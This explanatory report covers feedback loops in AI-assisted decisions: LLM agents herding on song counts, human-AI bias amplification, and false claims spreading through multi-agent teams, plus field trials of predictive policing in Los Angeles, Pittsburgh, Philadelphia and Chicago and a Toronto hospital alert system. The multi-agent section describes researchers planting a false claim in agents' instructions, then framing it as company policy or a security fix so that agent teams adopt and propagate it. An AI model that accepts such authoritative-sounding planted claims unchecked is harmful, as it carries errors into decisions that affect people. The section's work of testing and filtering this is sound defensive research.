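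The main pattern held after two changes to the set-up. Making the eight non-reasoning models' answers less random did not reduce their average divergence. Letting every agent read 12 songs instead of four lowered average divergence from 1.19 to 0.75 but reduced unpredictability only slightly.

### How far the human comparison goes

Hashemi and colleagues call their comparison with people qualitative, so the figures of nine and four times are only a rough guide. People in Music Lab listened to songs, chose how many to try and decided what to download, whereas the agents read lyrics, always tried four songs and made recommendations. A fair test would give people the same task as the agents.

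Differences in taste may also inflate the ratios. Without any influence, the models' recommendations were much more concentrated on a few songs than people's downloads were. The divergence formula gives great weight to a song that becomes popular when its independent share was very small. A song that rises to a 10% share adds 0.46 to the sum if its independent share was 0.1%, but only 0.16 if it was 2%. The models could therefore score higher than people even if the counts influenced both equally. The unpredictability measure does not have this weighting, and its gap between models and people is smaller, with non-reasoning models a little more than twice as unpredictable as people.

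People tend to pick songs near the top of any list, even one in random order, but most of the models showed little sign of this. Some of the human herding under strong influence may come from this habit of choosing from the top of the list. If so, the comparison understates how much more the models respond to popularity itself than people do.

Each world also contained copies of a single model. The invented listeners gave the copies different tastes, but all the copies shared whatever tendency the model had to follow a count. A mixture of models, or of models and people, might herd less.

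### A loop between people and an AI

In Music Lab, people influence one another through a shared count. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments, with 1,401 people in total, on a loop that passes through an AI's training.

In the first experiment, 50 people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time. Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition model on these 5,000 answers. The model answered "more sad" for 65.3% of new sets, so the bias grew from about 3 percentage points to about 15.

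The bias grew because the training labels were noisy, with only 63% of them correct. When the researchers used correct labels but switched 3% of them towards "more sad", the model's bias stayed at 3 points. When they used random labels with the same tilt, its output was "more sad" every time. A model that cannot tell the cases apart gets the most labels right by always giving the more common one, as in Taori and Hashimoto's example of doctors and nurses.

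Another 50 people then did the task with the biased model. On each trial, they gave their own answer, saw the model's answer and could then change theirs. Working alone, these people had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. With the model, their first answers, given before they saw the model's answer for that set, were "more sad" 50.7% of the time in the first of six blocks of trials and 61.4% in the last. Their final bias of 11 points was more than three times that of the people whose answers had trained the model.

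To test whether the effect required an AI, Glickman and Sharot replaced the model with people. A new group of 50 saw the first group's answers and then judged other sets on their own. They answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, which was not significantly more often than the first group. Further groups of 50 saw either these people's answers or the model's, with a label that identified the source correctly or incorrectly.

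| Whose answers participants saw | What researchers told them | Average rise in "more sad" answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 6.4 points |
| AI | Another person | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 2.5 points |
| People | Another person | 0.9 points (not significant) |

Both the answers themselves and the label saying who gave them affected people's responses. The model's answers were more biased than people's and probably more consistent, which makes a pattern easier to learn. People also gave more weight to answers they thought came from an AI. When they disagreed with answers correctly labelled as the AI's, they changed their own about 33% of the time, compared with 11% for answers they knew came from people.

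An accurate AI improved people's own judgements in a second experiment, in which 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. They worked in turn with an algorithm that was always correct, one that was about 25 points too high on average, and one that made random errors. With the accurate algorithm, people's average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. With the biased one, their estimates rose by about 2 points. In follow-up experiments with 50 people each and more practice, error fell by 3.6 points with the accurate algorithm, and bias rose by 5.0 points with the biased one. People gave their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's, so they could not simply copy it. They also underestimated how much the biased algorithm had influenced them.

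A third experiment, with 100 people, used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When asked for pictures of a financial manager, it produced White men 85% of the time. Participants saw six faces of different races and genders and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They picked a White man in 32.4% of trials before seeing the generated pictures and 38.2% afterwards. A control group, who saw abstract patterns instead, showed no significant change.

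None of these experiments completed the loop more than once. Glickman and Sharot did not retrain the model on the answers of the people it had influenced, so they did not test whether the bias would keep growing. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that such loops make each new generation of models more distorted than the last. The threefold growth in the faces experiment makes this plausible for noisy judgements, but the bias may not keep growing in later rounds.

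### From songs and faces to benefits and arrests

These experiments provide stronger evidence of causation than the police and hospital simulations because they used random assignment. The researchers controlled what participants saw in each world, so the visible counts must have caused the herding. But the size of the effect is specific to the task. A song has no correct rating, and Music Lab measures its quality by its popularity among people who choose independently. Fraud is a matter of fact that an investigator can check against evidence, so errors should be easier to correct than in a matter of taste.

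Evidence helps only if people examine it and can interpret it. Ambiguous welfare claims may be closer to Frey and van de Rijt's difficult questions, where early mistakes survived 100 answers. Investigators, like Hashemi and colleagues' agents, also have time for only a few cases. A claim that nobody opens cannot produce a fraud finding, just as a song that no agent picked from the list could not gain a recommendation. Divergence fell when agents read 12 songs, which suggests that examining more cases would reduce the effect of early choices but not remove it.

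*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* describes hiring experiments, which come closer to a consequential decision. People working with a moderately biased AI copied its racial preferences almost exactly, whichever group it favoured. This weakens the case for treating a human reviewer as an automatic safeguard. Professionals with training, more time and responsibility for mistakes might resist the bias better, or they might defer more if disagreeing with the software creates extra work. Glickman and Sharot also leave open how long the bias they produced would last, and a caseworker may see the same system's scores every day for years.

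## Experiments that track an error through a team of AI agents

In an agent team, several AI agents exchange written messages and build on one another's work, whereas the simulated listeners that Hashemi and colleagues studied shared only a running count of recommendations. One agent's false statement can therefore become another's starting point. Suppose the imaginary welfare agency uses three agents to prepare a decision about Anna. One summarises her file, another calculates what she owes, and a third drafts the letter. If the summary contains the false fraud finding, the other two may carry it into the letter without opening the file.

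### Chains, stars and meshes

Developers usually connect agents in one of three ways. In a chain, each agent hands its work to the next. In a star, a coordinator gives tasks to the other agents and combines their results. Those agents see little of one another's output. In a mesh, every agent reads every message, as in a group chat.

To follow an error, researchers plant a recognisable false claim, save all the messages, and count the agents whose output states the claim or depends on it. They do not count agents that mention the claim only to reject it.

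In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tracked a planted claim through teams of three or four agents. They used six popular frameworks for building agent teams, two for each arrangement. They planted the claim, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, in the first agent's standing instructions. They then measured S(t), the share of agents that had adopted the claim at step t.

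By the end, S(t) had reached 100% in five of the six frameworks and averaged 89% in the sixth, a chain. The claim spread one agent at a time in the chains, spread suddenly in the stars once the coordinator adopted it, and reached nearly every agent in the meshes within three steps. Some teams included a reviewer or quality checker, but this did not reliably stop the spread.

In a star, how far a planted claim spread depended on where it started. A claim planted with the coordinator reached 100% of the team in both star frameworks, but one planted with a worker reached only 16% in CrewAI and 10% in LangGraph. One worker is 25% of a four-agent team, so if these percentages are shares of the team, even the worker with the planted claim often failed to repeat it.

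The results also depended on how authoritative the claim seemed. In a separate test, Xie and colleagues inserted a false claim as an ordinary message and checked whether it appeared in the team's final product. It seldom did, except in one framework's maths tasks, where it appeared in 47% of runs. When they reworded the claim as company policy or a security fix, it appeared in 77% to 100% of runs in five of the six frameworks, and in 32% to 52% in the sixth, CrewAI. CrewAI and LangGraph both arrange their agents in a star, but LangGraph's rate was at least 98%, so the arrangement alone does not determine how far an error gets.

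### The adoption equation

Xie and colleagues describe the spread with two probabilities. In each round, an agent that has adopted the claim drops it with probability δ. An agent that has not adopted it gets a separate chance β of doing so from each adopter whose messages it reads. If sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i has adopted the claim at round t, then

sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − βsⱼ(t))]

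where the product runs over every agent j whose messages agent i reads. S(t) is the average of these probabilities across the team. With β at 0.37, an agent that reads one adopter has a 37% chance of adopting the claim in that round, and an agent that reads four has an 84% chance.

To estimate β and δ, the researchers ran teams of five agents for five rounds, 20 times per arrangement. They replaced the false claim with a meaningless codeword, which made it easy to detect when an agent adopted it.

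| Arrangement | β | δ | Agents reached by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| Chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with some links back | 0.85 | 0.02 | 82% |
| Mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The mesh had the lowest β, but the codeword still reached almost every agent in it because each one read four others. The values of δ were close to zero, so agents almost never dropped the codeword once they had it. The equation closely matched the average curves, but this was an easy test because the researchers adjusted two numbers to fit four points. Repeating a codeword also requires less of an agent than relying on a false claim does.

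While few agents have adopted a claim, the equation predicts that their number will grow if βρ is greater than δ. Here ρ is the spectral radius, a measure of how strongly a network's links multiply a signal that keeps circulating. It is 4 for a mesh of five agents and 2 for a star of five. The ratio βρ/δ is similar to the reproduction number. But ρ is 0 for a one-way chain, because nothing returns to an earlier agent, so the rule predicts no growth in the arrangement where the codeword reached 92% of agents. The rule describes growth over many rounds, but an error can pass through a chain of five agents in four hand-offs.

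An organisation would have to measure β in its own system, because the value varied between frameworks when Xie and colleagues fitted the equation to logs from their tests with inserted messages. It was 0.22 for CrewAI and 0.47 for LangGraph, and the two chain frameworks also differed, at 0.59 and 0.99. In principle, a β measured in one team should apply to another with similar agents, because β describes the agents and ρ describes their arrangement. The researchers call their growth rule a heuristic and not a calibrated predictor of risk.

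They also argue that errors become harder to correct over time. They cite the number of rounds that contained the error before a correction arrived, which rose from 1.0 when they intervened at step 2 to 3.9 at step 6. That number would rise with delay even if every correction worked immediately, so it shows that late corrections leave more work to redo, but not that agents resist them.

### Blocking false claims between agents

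Xie and colleagues then tested a filter that sits between the agents. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. Matching claims pass, and contradictory ones go back to the sender for rewriting. The fast setting lets uncertain claims through with a warning label. The balanced setting checks uncertain claims from influential agents, such as a coordinator, and the strict setting checks every uncertain claim. The filter makes these checks with a language model and a store of reference facts.

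The researchers tested the filter on one framework for each arrangement and compared it with two existing safety tools and with asking agents to review their own work. The last column gives the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads or writes.

| Method | Final product free of the planted claim | Free of it and usable | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own work | 32% | 32% | 12,700 |
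| Filter, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,200 |
| Filter, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,800 |
| Filter, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,600 |
| Message guardrail | 79% | 11% | 19,900 |
| Control of message routes | 76% | 16% | 13,300 |

The two existing tools kept out most planted claims but seldom left a usable result. The filter did much better on average, but it was weaker in some cases. In LangGraph, for example, the fast setting kept the final product clean in only 58% of runs when the claim was worded as company policy. Blocking claims was essential. When the researchers kept the checks but removed blocking and rewriting, only 3% of final products were clean, about the same as with no defence.

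In LangGraph, the fast filter cut β from 0.42 to 0.07, which slowed the error enough that it had reached only 18% of agents when the job ended, compared with 80% without the filter. The fitted δ was 0, so βρ was still larger than δ, and the equation predicts that the error would have kept spreading in a longer job.

This defence also depends on accurate reference facts. If the welfare agency loaded its own files into the store, the filter would accept the false finding about Anna, just as the cautious algorithms for linked records would. The filter would also block any agent that contradicted that finding.

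### Chains in which errors shrank

A longer chain can also give agents more chances to correct a mistake. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) studied hallucinations, the false or unsupported statements that language models produce without anyone planting them. They ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three on ten topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote a new answer.

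The researchers split every answer into single claims and scored each claim from 0 (well supported) to 1 (unsupported), using reference facts and a language model as judge. The average score fell from 0.413 to 0.345 in the two-agent chains and from 0.422 to 0.272 in the three-agent chains. They also matched claims in consecutive answers to see what happened to each claim.

| Outcome | First to second agent | Second to third agent |
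|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 31.8% | 38.6% |
| Error became less serious | 18.5% | 20.4% |
| Error persisted | 24.7% | 17.9% |
| Error became more serious | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| Claim deleted | 10.6% | 12.1% |
| Correct claim distorted or needlessly removed | 3.4% | 4.1% |
| Claim changed in another way | 2.1% | 1.3% |

Some of the improvement in the hallucination score came from answers with less content. In the three-agent chains, factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, as the hallucination score improved. A single model that could look up documents was more accurate, at 0.815, but had a worse hallucination score than the three-agent chains.

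The choice of models also explains part of the improvement. According to the reported averages, GPT-5.3 always wrote first in these runs, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third, so each step also brought in a different model. Jamshidi and colleagues varied the order in another comparison, where GPT-5.3 scored 0.418 when it wrote first and 0.326 or 0.338 when it wrote last. This suggests that seeing earlier answers did help, but the score fell by only 0.08 to 0.09, compared with 0.15 in the main three-agent runs.

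Measurement is another source of uncertainty. When the researchers scored answers without first splitting them into claims, the final score rose from 0.272 to 0.338. This increase of 0.066 is almost as large as the average drop of 0.072 from adding an agent.

Their design also included chains of five and seven agents and runs with planted errors, but they report no results for either. The results from shorter chains give little basis for predicting how the longer ones would behave. Under their equation for a stable chain, each improvement should be smaller than the last, so the score would level off. In the three-agent chains, however, the score fell by 0.071 and then by 0.079, perhaps because the third model was different.

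The kind of error may explain why these chains improved while those of Xie and colleagues did not. A language model can often correct a mistake about photosynthesis because its training covered the subject extensively, but it has no independent way to check whether a company has moved its data. Anna's fraud finding is closer to the second case, since only the agency's evidence could disprove it. The two experiments also used different models, instructions and measures, so this explanation still needs a direct test.

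### What the figure of 17.2 measures

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team, giving each the same total budget for reasoning. The teams were stars (which have a coordinator), meshes, hybrids of the two, and independent agents, which work separately until a final step merges their answers. The first version of the paper covered 180 configurations, each a combination of a model, an arrangement and a set of tasks. It reported an "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for meshes, 5.1 for hybrids and 4.4 for stars.

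In the Google Research blog post *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, Kim and Liu (2026) describe the figure of 17.2 as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. The figure cannot measure spread between independent agents, because they exchange no messages. It also does not fit the first version's definition, which is a team's failure rate divided by a single agent's. Single agents succeeded 46.6% of the time and independent teams 37.0%, so their failure rates were 53.4% and 63.0%, a ratio of 1.18. A ratio of 17.2 would require a team failure rate of more than 900%.

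The revised paper separates two measures. One is the ratio of failure rates, which is only about 1.1 to 1.3. The other keeps the earlier figures of 4.4 to 17.2, but its formal definition now makes it an estimate of extra work, based on the tokens in the agents' logs. The revised introduction still describes these figures as errors reaching the output, which the definition does not support. Each arrangement also has a single figure for all tasks, so the statistical analysis cannot separate the figure's effect from that of anything else that differs between arrangements.

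Other results changed as the study grew to 260 configurations and from four sets of tasks to six. The predictive model now explains 37% of the variation in success on held-out data, down from 51%. In the first version, higher amplification was associated with significantly worse performance on tasks that required many tools, but this effect disappeared in the revision. The most robust result is that extra agents help less or even hurt performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time.

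Kim and colleagues also counted particular kinds of mistake, which are more useful for comparing arrangements than the figure of 17.2.

| Mistake | Single agent | Independent agents | Team with a coordinator | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts itself | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 9.1% | 11.5% |
| Calculation drifts by over 5% | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Leaves out earlier information | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 8.3% | 11.2% |
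| Agents misunderstand each other | None possible | 0% | 1.8% | 3.2% |

Independent agents made about as many mistakes as single agents, while teams whose members checked each other's work made fewer. Misunderstandings were most common in the hybrid teams, at 12.4%. Overall, factual errors were 22.7% less frequent in teams with some form of checking and 4.6% more frequent in independent teams. The 4.6% increase suggests a much smaller effect than the "17.2 times" figure.

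Fewer factual mistakes did not always mean more completed tasks. On financial analysis, which splits easily into separate parts, a coordinator raised the success rate from 35% to 63%. On a Minecraft planning task, where each action changes what is possible next, a single agent succeeded 57% of the time, while every kind of team succeeded only 17% to 35% of the time. Errors passing between agents may have contributed, but each team also had to spend part of a fixed budget on communication. Independent teams did not always do worse than single agents. In a later check on web research, they scored 35% with GPT-5.2, compared with 45% for single agents, but did slightly better than single agents with two Gemini 3 models.

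### When agents make the same mistakes

Checking works best when the checker's mistakes differ from those of the agent it checks. Suppose each of three reviewing agents misses 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, only 0.8% of errors get past all three. But suppose instead that 15 of every 100 errors fool all three, and that each reviewer separately misses five of the other 85. About 15% of errors then get past all three, but testing the reviewers one at a time would not reveal this because each still misses 20%.

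None of the three studies reports how often agents made the same mistake. The closest evidence is Kim and colleagues' finding that teams whose agents wrote very similar outputs succeeded slightly less often, with a correlation of −0.14. Similar outputs can also be correct, so this does not show that the agents shared errors. When agents do share errors, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent agents.

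Using different models may reduce the overlap in errors, but it can also add a weaker member to the team. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web research tasks. The seven with a coordinator scored an average of 12.6 percentage points below teams using only the stronger model, while the six meshes scored 2.0 points above. The comparison measured success, so it does not show whether the mixed teams shared fewer errors.

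Shared mistakes can also distort the experiments. Jamshidi and colleagues used a language model to help judge the answers, so a mistake common to the judge and the agents that wrote the answers could pass as correct. If later agents tended to replace unusual mistakes with common ones, the hallucination score would improve more than the accuracy of the answers.

The adoption equation has a related weakness, because it treats each message as an independent chance to persuade an agent. If an agent reads messages from four adopters and β is 0.37, its chance of adopting the claim is 84% only if the four chances are independent. If the agent finds either all four messages convincing or none of them, the chance stays at 37%. Fitting β could hide this problem, because the fitted value would be lower for a mesh, as it was in the codeword test.

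### From test tasks to working systems

None of these studies observed a team doing an organisation's ordinary work. A planted error can show how far a mistake travels but not how often agents make one. If the welfare agency's first agent made a serious mistake in 0.1% of files and every mistake reached the final letter, 0.1% of letters would be wrong. If it made serious mistakes in 5% of files and only a tenth of them reached the letter, 0.5% would be wrong. The team would look far safer in the second case when tested with planted errors, even though it would send five times as many wrong letters.

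The planted claims were also easier to trace than many real mistakes. Xie and colleagues recorded adoption as yes or no, and they acknowledge that this can miss an agent that partly accepts a false premise or gradually relaxes a rule. A caseworker's vague note that Anna "may have undeclared income" could change the tone of a summary, then a risk rating, without any agent repeating the original words.

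Teams in real use may also run for longer, keep memories between jobs and share their results with people. A human reviewer could catch an error that every agent had adopted, or could approve it because several agents agreed. The experiments tested neither possibility, and their errors had no consequences after the run ended. At the welfare agency, the letter about Anna would go into her file, where the next team of agents would read it as an official record.

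## Field studies of police forecasting and hospital warning systems

To study a decision system in daily use, researchers compare days, places or people with the system to those without it. The comparison they choose largely determines which kinds of feedback they can detect.

### Two maps in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles Police Department tested forecasting software in three divisions, Foothill, North Hollywood and Southwest, between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, patrol officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, and instructions to patrol them when they had time. A crime analyst and an algorithm each chose a set of boxes, and a random draw decided which set the officers got. The officers did not know there were two kinds of map. The algorithm used the same aftershock model that Lum and Isaac later ran on Oakland's drug-crime records.

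In *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) reported that an algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as analysts did in trials in Los Angeles and Kent, England. At the average amount of patrol time in Los Angeles, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and by 3.5% with the analysts' maps. Only the 7.4% fall was statistically significant, and the difference was too uncertain to show that the algorithm prevented more crime.

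Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, then used the trial's arrest records to look for racial bias. Brantingham and Mohler had a financial interest in the answer, as a disclosure in the journal version lists them as co-founders and directors of PredPol. The three researchers published the underlying counts, so others can rework the results.

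Across whole divisions, the ethnic mix of arrests hardly differed between analyst days and algorithm days. In Southwest, for example, Black people made up 66.4% of arrests on analyst days and 67.3% on algorithm days. For the three divisions together, chance alone would produce differences at least as large as those in the trial about 70% of the time (p = 0.70). The total number of arrests did not differ significantly either, but arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled.

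| Division | Arrests in analysts' boxes | Arrests in algorithm's boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, analysts' boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm's boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood (adjusted for number of days) | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

Brantingham and colleagues attribute the extra arrests to the larger amount of crime in the algorithm's boxes. Arrests per crime were significantly lower in Foothill and about the same in the other two divisions. But the crime counts behind these rates look too high. In Southwest, 1,937 crimes over 117 days would mean nearly 17 a day in less than a fifth of a square mile, while the whole city reported about 490 a day. The paper does not explain how crimes were counted. If the counts include crimes from days when a box was not in use, the last two columns are not true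 arrest rates, although they may still allow a rough comparison.

The evidence on race is also weaker inside the boxes, because police made few arrests there. In Southwest, Black people made up 69.6% of arrests in the analysts' boxes and 76.0% in the algorithm's, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 17. The division-wide figures are more precise, but only about 6% of the arrests on algorithm days took place in the boxes, so a change there would barely affect them.

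The trial also compared the algorithm only with human analysts, so if both sent officers too often to the same neighbourhoods, their arrest figures would match. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether arrests were biased on both the algorithm's days and the analysts' days, and they had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest.

### Why the trial could miss a runaway loop

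These results do not contradict the urn proof, in which patrols eventually concentrate in one area, because the trial did not meet the proof's conditions. The algorithm targeted burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which victims usually report whether or not an officer is nearby. Brantingham and colleagues warn that the outcome could be worse if a police force used arrests or crimes that officers pursue at their own discretion. For example, if arrests had been the input in this trial, the doubling of arrests would have given the algorithm's boxes about twice as many new records as the analysts' boxes.

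Alternating the maps from day to day also hides slow drift in the crime records. A crime that an officer discovers on an algorithm day enters the police database, which both the algorithm and the analyst can use the next morning. If patrols gradually inflated one neighbourhood's recorded crime by 20% over six months, police would send more officers there under both maps, and comparing algorithm days with analyst days would show no difference.

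The trial was probably too short for much drift to build up. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2021) gives 365 days as the suggested length of the records PredPol uses for its forecasts. If the Los Angeles algorithm used the same period, algorithm days would have made up only 17% of the days in its data by the end of the trial in Foothill, and 32% in Southwest. To look for drift, researchers would need to assign whole divisions to one method for several years and keep their training data separate.

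### Boxes that officers stopped receiving

Jabri, an economist, studied a police force in an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people. Before 20 November 2019, PredPol chose the force's day-shift patrol boxes using aggravated assaults, car break-ins, vehicle thefts, robberies and calls about gunshots. The force then added burglaries of homes and businesses, which changed the boxes. PredPol kept calculating the old set but didn't send it to officers. This let Jabri compare boxes that officers received with boxes that met the same criteria but were never shown to officers, after adjusting for location and recent crime.

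| Events per 1,000 boxes per shift | Average in PredPol boxes | Estimated effect of sending officers the box |
|---|---|---|
| Serious property and violent crimes | 9.3 | −2.9 |
| The same crimes, including the eight surrounding boxes | 25.3 | −4.8 |
| Calls about gunshots | 0.49 | +0.58 |
| Traffic incidents | 1.7 | +0.78 (not significant at the usual 5% level) |

The fall in serious crime is 31% of the average, and the figures for the surrounding boxes show no sign that crime simply moved there. But the estimates are imprecise. For serious crime in the boxes, the 95% confidence interval runs from almost no effect to a fall of nearly 6. The estimated increase in calls about gunshots is larger than the average number of such calls, so its direction is more believable than its size. Jabri also compared boxes just above and just below PredPol's estimated cut-off and found a larger fall in serious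 crime, of 5.0 per 1,000. The force kept no record of where officers went, so both methods measure the effect of sending officers a box rather than of time spent there.

Jabri concludes that the direction of the feedback depends on the type of crime. When patrols prevent robberies or thefts, fewer are recorded and the next forecast falls, which is negative feedback. When patrols lead to more calls about gunshots, the next forecast rises. If PredPol gave every event equal weight, the estimated falls would outweigh the rises by about five to one. Traffic incidents were not an input, but adding them could create positive feedback because officers find such offences by being present.

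Negative feedback prevents runaway concentration but can still make a forecast wrong. Suppose a district would have 10 burglaries a month without patrols, and each burglary in the forecast brings enough patrols to prevent 0.3 of a burglary. A forecast of 10 leads to 7 recorded burglaries, so the next forecast is lower and brings fewer patrols. With repeated retraining, the forecast and the records settle at 10/1.3, or about 7.7. The forecast then matches the records but is 23% below the 10 burglaries that would occur without patrols. A commander who mistook 7.7 for the level without patrols might move officers elsewhere and see burglaries rise.

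Jabri also found suggestive but inconclusive evidence of racial disparities in arrests. In the patrol boxes and their surroundings, arrests of White people for serious violent crime were 68% lower than the number estimated without the boxes, while arrests of Black people were 24% higher. The rise for Black people was not statistically significant on its own, but the difference between the two changes was (p = 0.019). Arrests in traffic incidents also shifted disproportionately towards Black people (p = 0.047). The disparity was not significant for serious property crime, or for violent crime when Jabri left out the surrounding boxes.

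Both Jabri and the Los Angeles team could be right. Jabri compared receiving a box with not receiving one, whereas officers in Los Angeles had boxes to patrol every day. If sending officers to boxes of any kind caused a racial disparity, it would appear in Jabri's comparison but could cancel out in the Los Angeles one.

### Trials in Pittsburgh and Philadelphia

A year-long trial in Pittsburgh found that forecast-led patrols could reduce violence with very few arrests (Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill, 2020, *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*). The researchers divided each of the city's six police zones into halves. Each week, they gave officers the predicted hot spots in one half and withheld those in the other. The halves then swapped roles. Hot spots that officers received had an average of 12.9 extra patrols a week, compared with 1.9 in the others. They also had 24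 fewer serious violent crimes over the year, a reduction of 25.3%.

Officers made only four arrests during more than 24,000 patrols and the half-hour after each patrol. Police policy told them to talk with residents and avoid zero-tolerance enforcement, so the low number may be due more to how they patrolled than to how the software chose the locations. Even so, sending officers to predicted hot spots does not always lead to many new arrest records.

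Fitzpatrick and colleagues chose to forecast homicide, rape, robbery and aggravated assault partly to limit feedback, because reports of these crimes depend less on police presence than records of drug offences do. For long-lasting hot spots, a simple 12-month average of past crimes was the most accurate of ten methods. For temporary hot spots, they used a neural network that also learned from emergency calls and other crimes. Patrols could have influenced some of those inputs, and the weekly switching would have hidden slow drift much as the daily switching did in Los Angeles.

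Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, randomly assigned whole districts. In some, officers heard about the predicted areas at roll call. In others, a marked or unmarked police car was also assigned to patrol those areas. The remaining districts carried on as usual. The trial had a three-month phase for property crime and another for violent crime, and districts were randomly assigned again for the second.

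Property crime was 31% lower than expected where marked cars patrolled, but there were too few crimes for the difference to be statistically significant. In the violent-crime phase, only 24 violent crimes occurred in the target areas of the five comparison districts during the trial's shifts. Violent crime was higher in the districts with marked cars, but this difference could also have been due to chance.

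Ratcliffe and colleagues also sent observers on 101 patrols. At least half of the observed cars spent only about three and a half hours of an eight-hour shift in the target areas. Some officers left to deal with arrests, and some cars broke down.

HunchLab, the forecasting program in this trial, added a little randomness to its choice of areas because officers in another city had complained that repeated visits to the same place were boring. This made the forecasts less accurate but, like the randomness Google's engineers recommended, could also have weakened feedback.

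### Chicago's list of people

Chicago's police used forecasts of people as well as places. In 2013, the department put 426 people on its Strategic Subject List, which was meant to identify those at highest risk of gun violence. BBC News' *Gun crime tech 'failed to save lives' in Chicago* reports that one factor was how many of a person's contacts had been arrested with someone who later became a homicide victim. A person could therefore rank highly because of a victim two links away whom they had never met.

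Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it, and studied citywide homicide trends. The list did not measurably change its members' chances of being shot or killed, or the number of homicides in the city. But BBC News reports that people on the list were 2.88 times as likely as the comparison group to be arrested for a shooting.

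The abstract of *Predictions put into practice* suggests that some officers may have used the list to find suspects for unsolved shootings. That would explain why arrests rose without any change in the number of victims. But the comparison was not randomised, so people on the list may have differed from the comparison group in ways the records did not show. The arrests may also have been justified, if the list led police to people who had committed shootings.

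Police later treated arrests as evidence that the list worked. According to Chicago magazine, the department announced in 2016 that 80% of people arrested in connection with shootings that year were on it. If being on the list caused the whole 2.88-fold difference in the pilot, about 65% of the shooting arrests of people on it would not have happened without the list. An arrest rate partly produced by the list cannot be an independent test of it. The department also said that three in four shooting victims were on the list, which is a better test because the police do not decide who gets shot. However, the magazine noted that outsiders could not verify the list's accuracy.

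*Patrolling the Future* (2020), an undergraduate thesis, found that people eligible for the list were 2.07 times as likely as similar people outside it to be acquitted of all charges. This would be expected if police arrested them on weaker evidence. However, the result came mainly from people with earlier drug arrests, and eligibility does not show that an officer used the list in a particular case.

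The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) appeared after the city had stopped using the list and a successor model. The police department had received $3.8 million in federal grants to develop them. The Community Resource Hub's page on the advisory lists unreliable scores, poor training and weak control over access among the inspectors' concerns. According to the page, police actions influenced by the models may also have penalized people for arrests that did not lead to convictions.

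Arrests without convictions matter especially in a system that scores people's links to one another. If police arrest three friends together and a court later acquits all three, the joint arrest may still connect them in the data. Being on the list could then lead to an arrest, which could raise the scores of the people arrested at the same time. The Chicago studies provide evidence only that being on the list led to more arrests. They do not show how often an arrest led to wrong decisions about friends, so they give no estimate of the reproduction number. Researchers might be able to calculate one from the department's arrest records and old versions of the list.

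### One hundred alerts in a Toronto hospital

CHARTwatch has monitored patients on a general medical ward at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since October 2020, alerting staff when a patient is at high risk of dying or needing intensive care. Unexpected deaths fell by 26% after its introduction, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *CHARTwatch reduces risk of unanticipated death by 26%* (2024). If the alerts caused any of that fall, they also changed the records that a future version would train on, producing contamination bias.

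Colacci, Adam and colleagues tried to measure this effect in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*. They followed 100 consecutive alerts, surveying clinicians at the time and reviewing patients' charts. Clinicians had already expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34. When they agreed with an alert, they were more likely to take further action, such as ordering tests or starting treatment.

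The survey and chart reviews recorded what clinicians thought and did, but they could not directly show what would have happened without an alert, so the team had to estimate how often alerts prevented deterioration. Of the rates they later simulated, they considered 10% the closest match for CHARTwatch. Alerts that clinicians already expected probably changed little, and alerts they rejected may have had no effect.

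The estimated effect of retraining comes entirely from simulation. The team assumed that alerts would prevent 10%, 30% or 50% of bad outcomes, then retrained models on the altered records. They also varied the type of model, how often they retrained it and its recall, the share of bad outcomes it predicted. For CHARTwatch, contamination lowered AUC by less than 2% at each retraining, but the losses added up, and five retrainings at just under 2% each could lower it by nearly a tenth.

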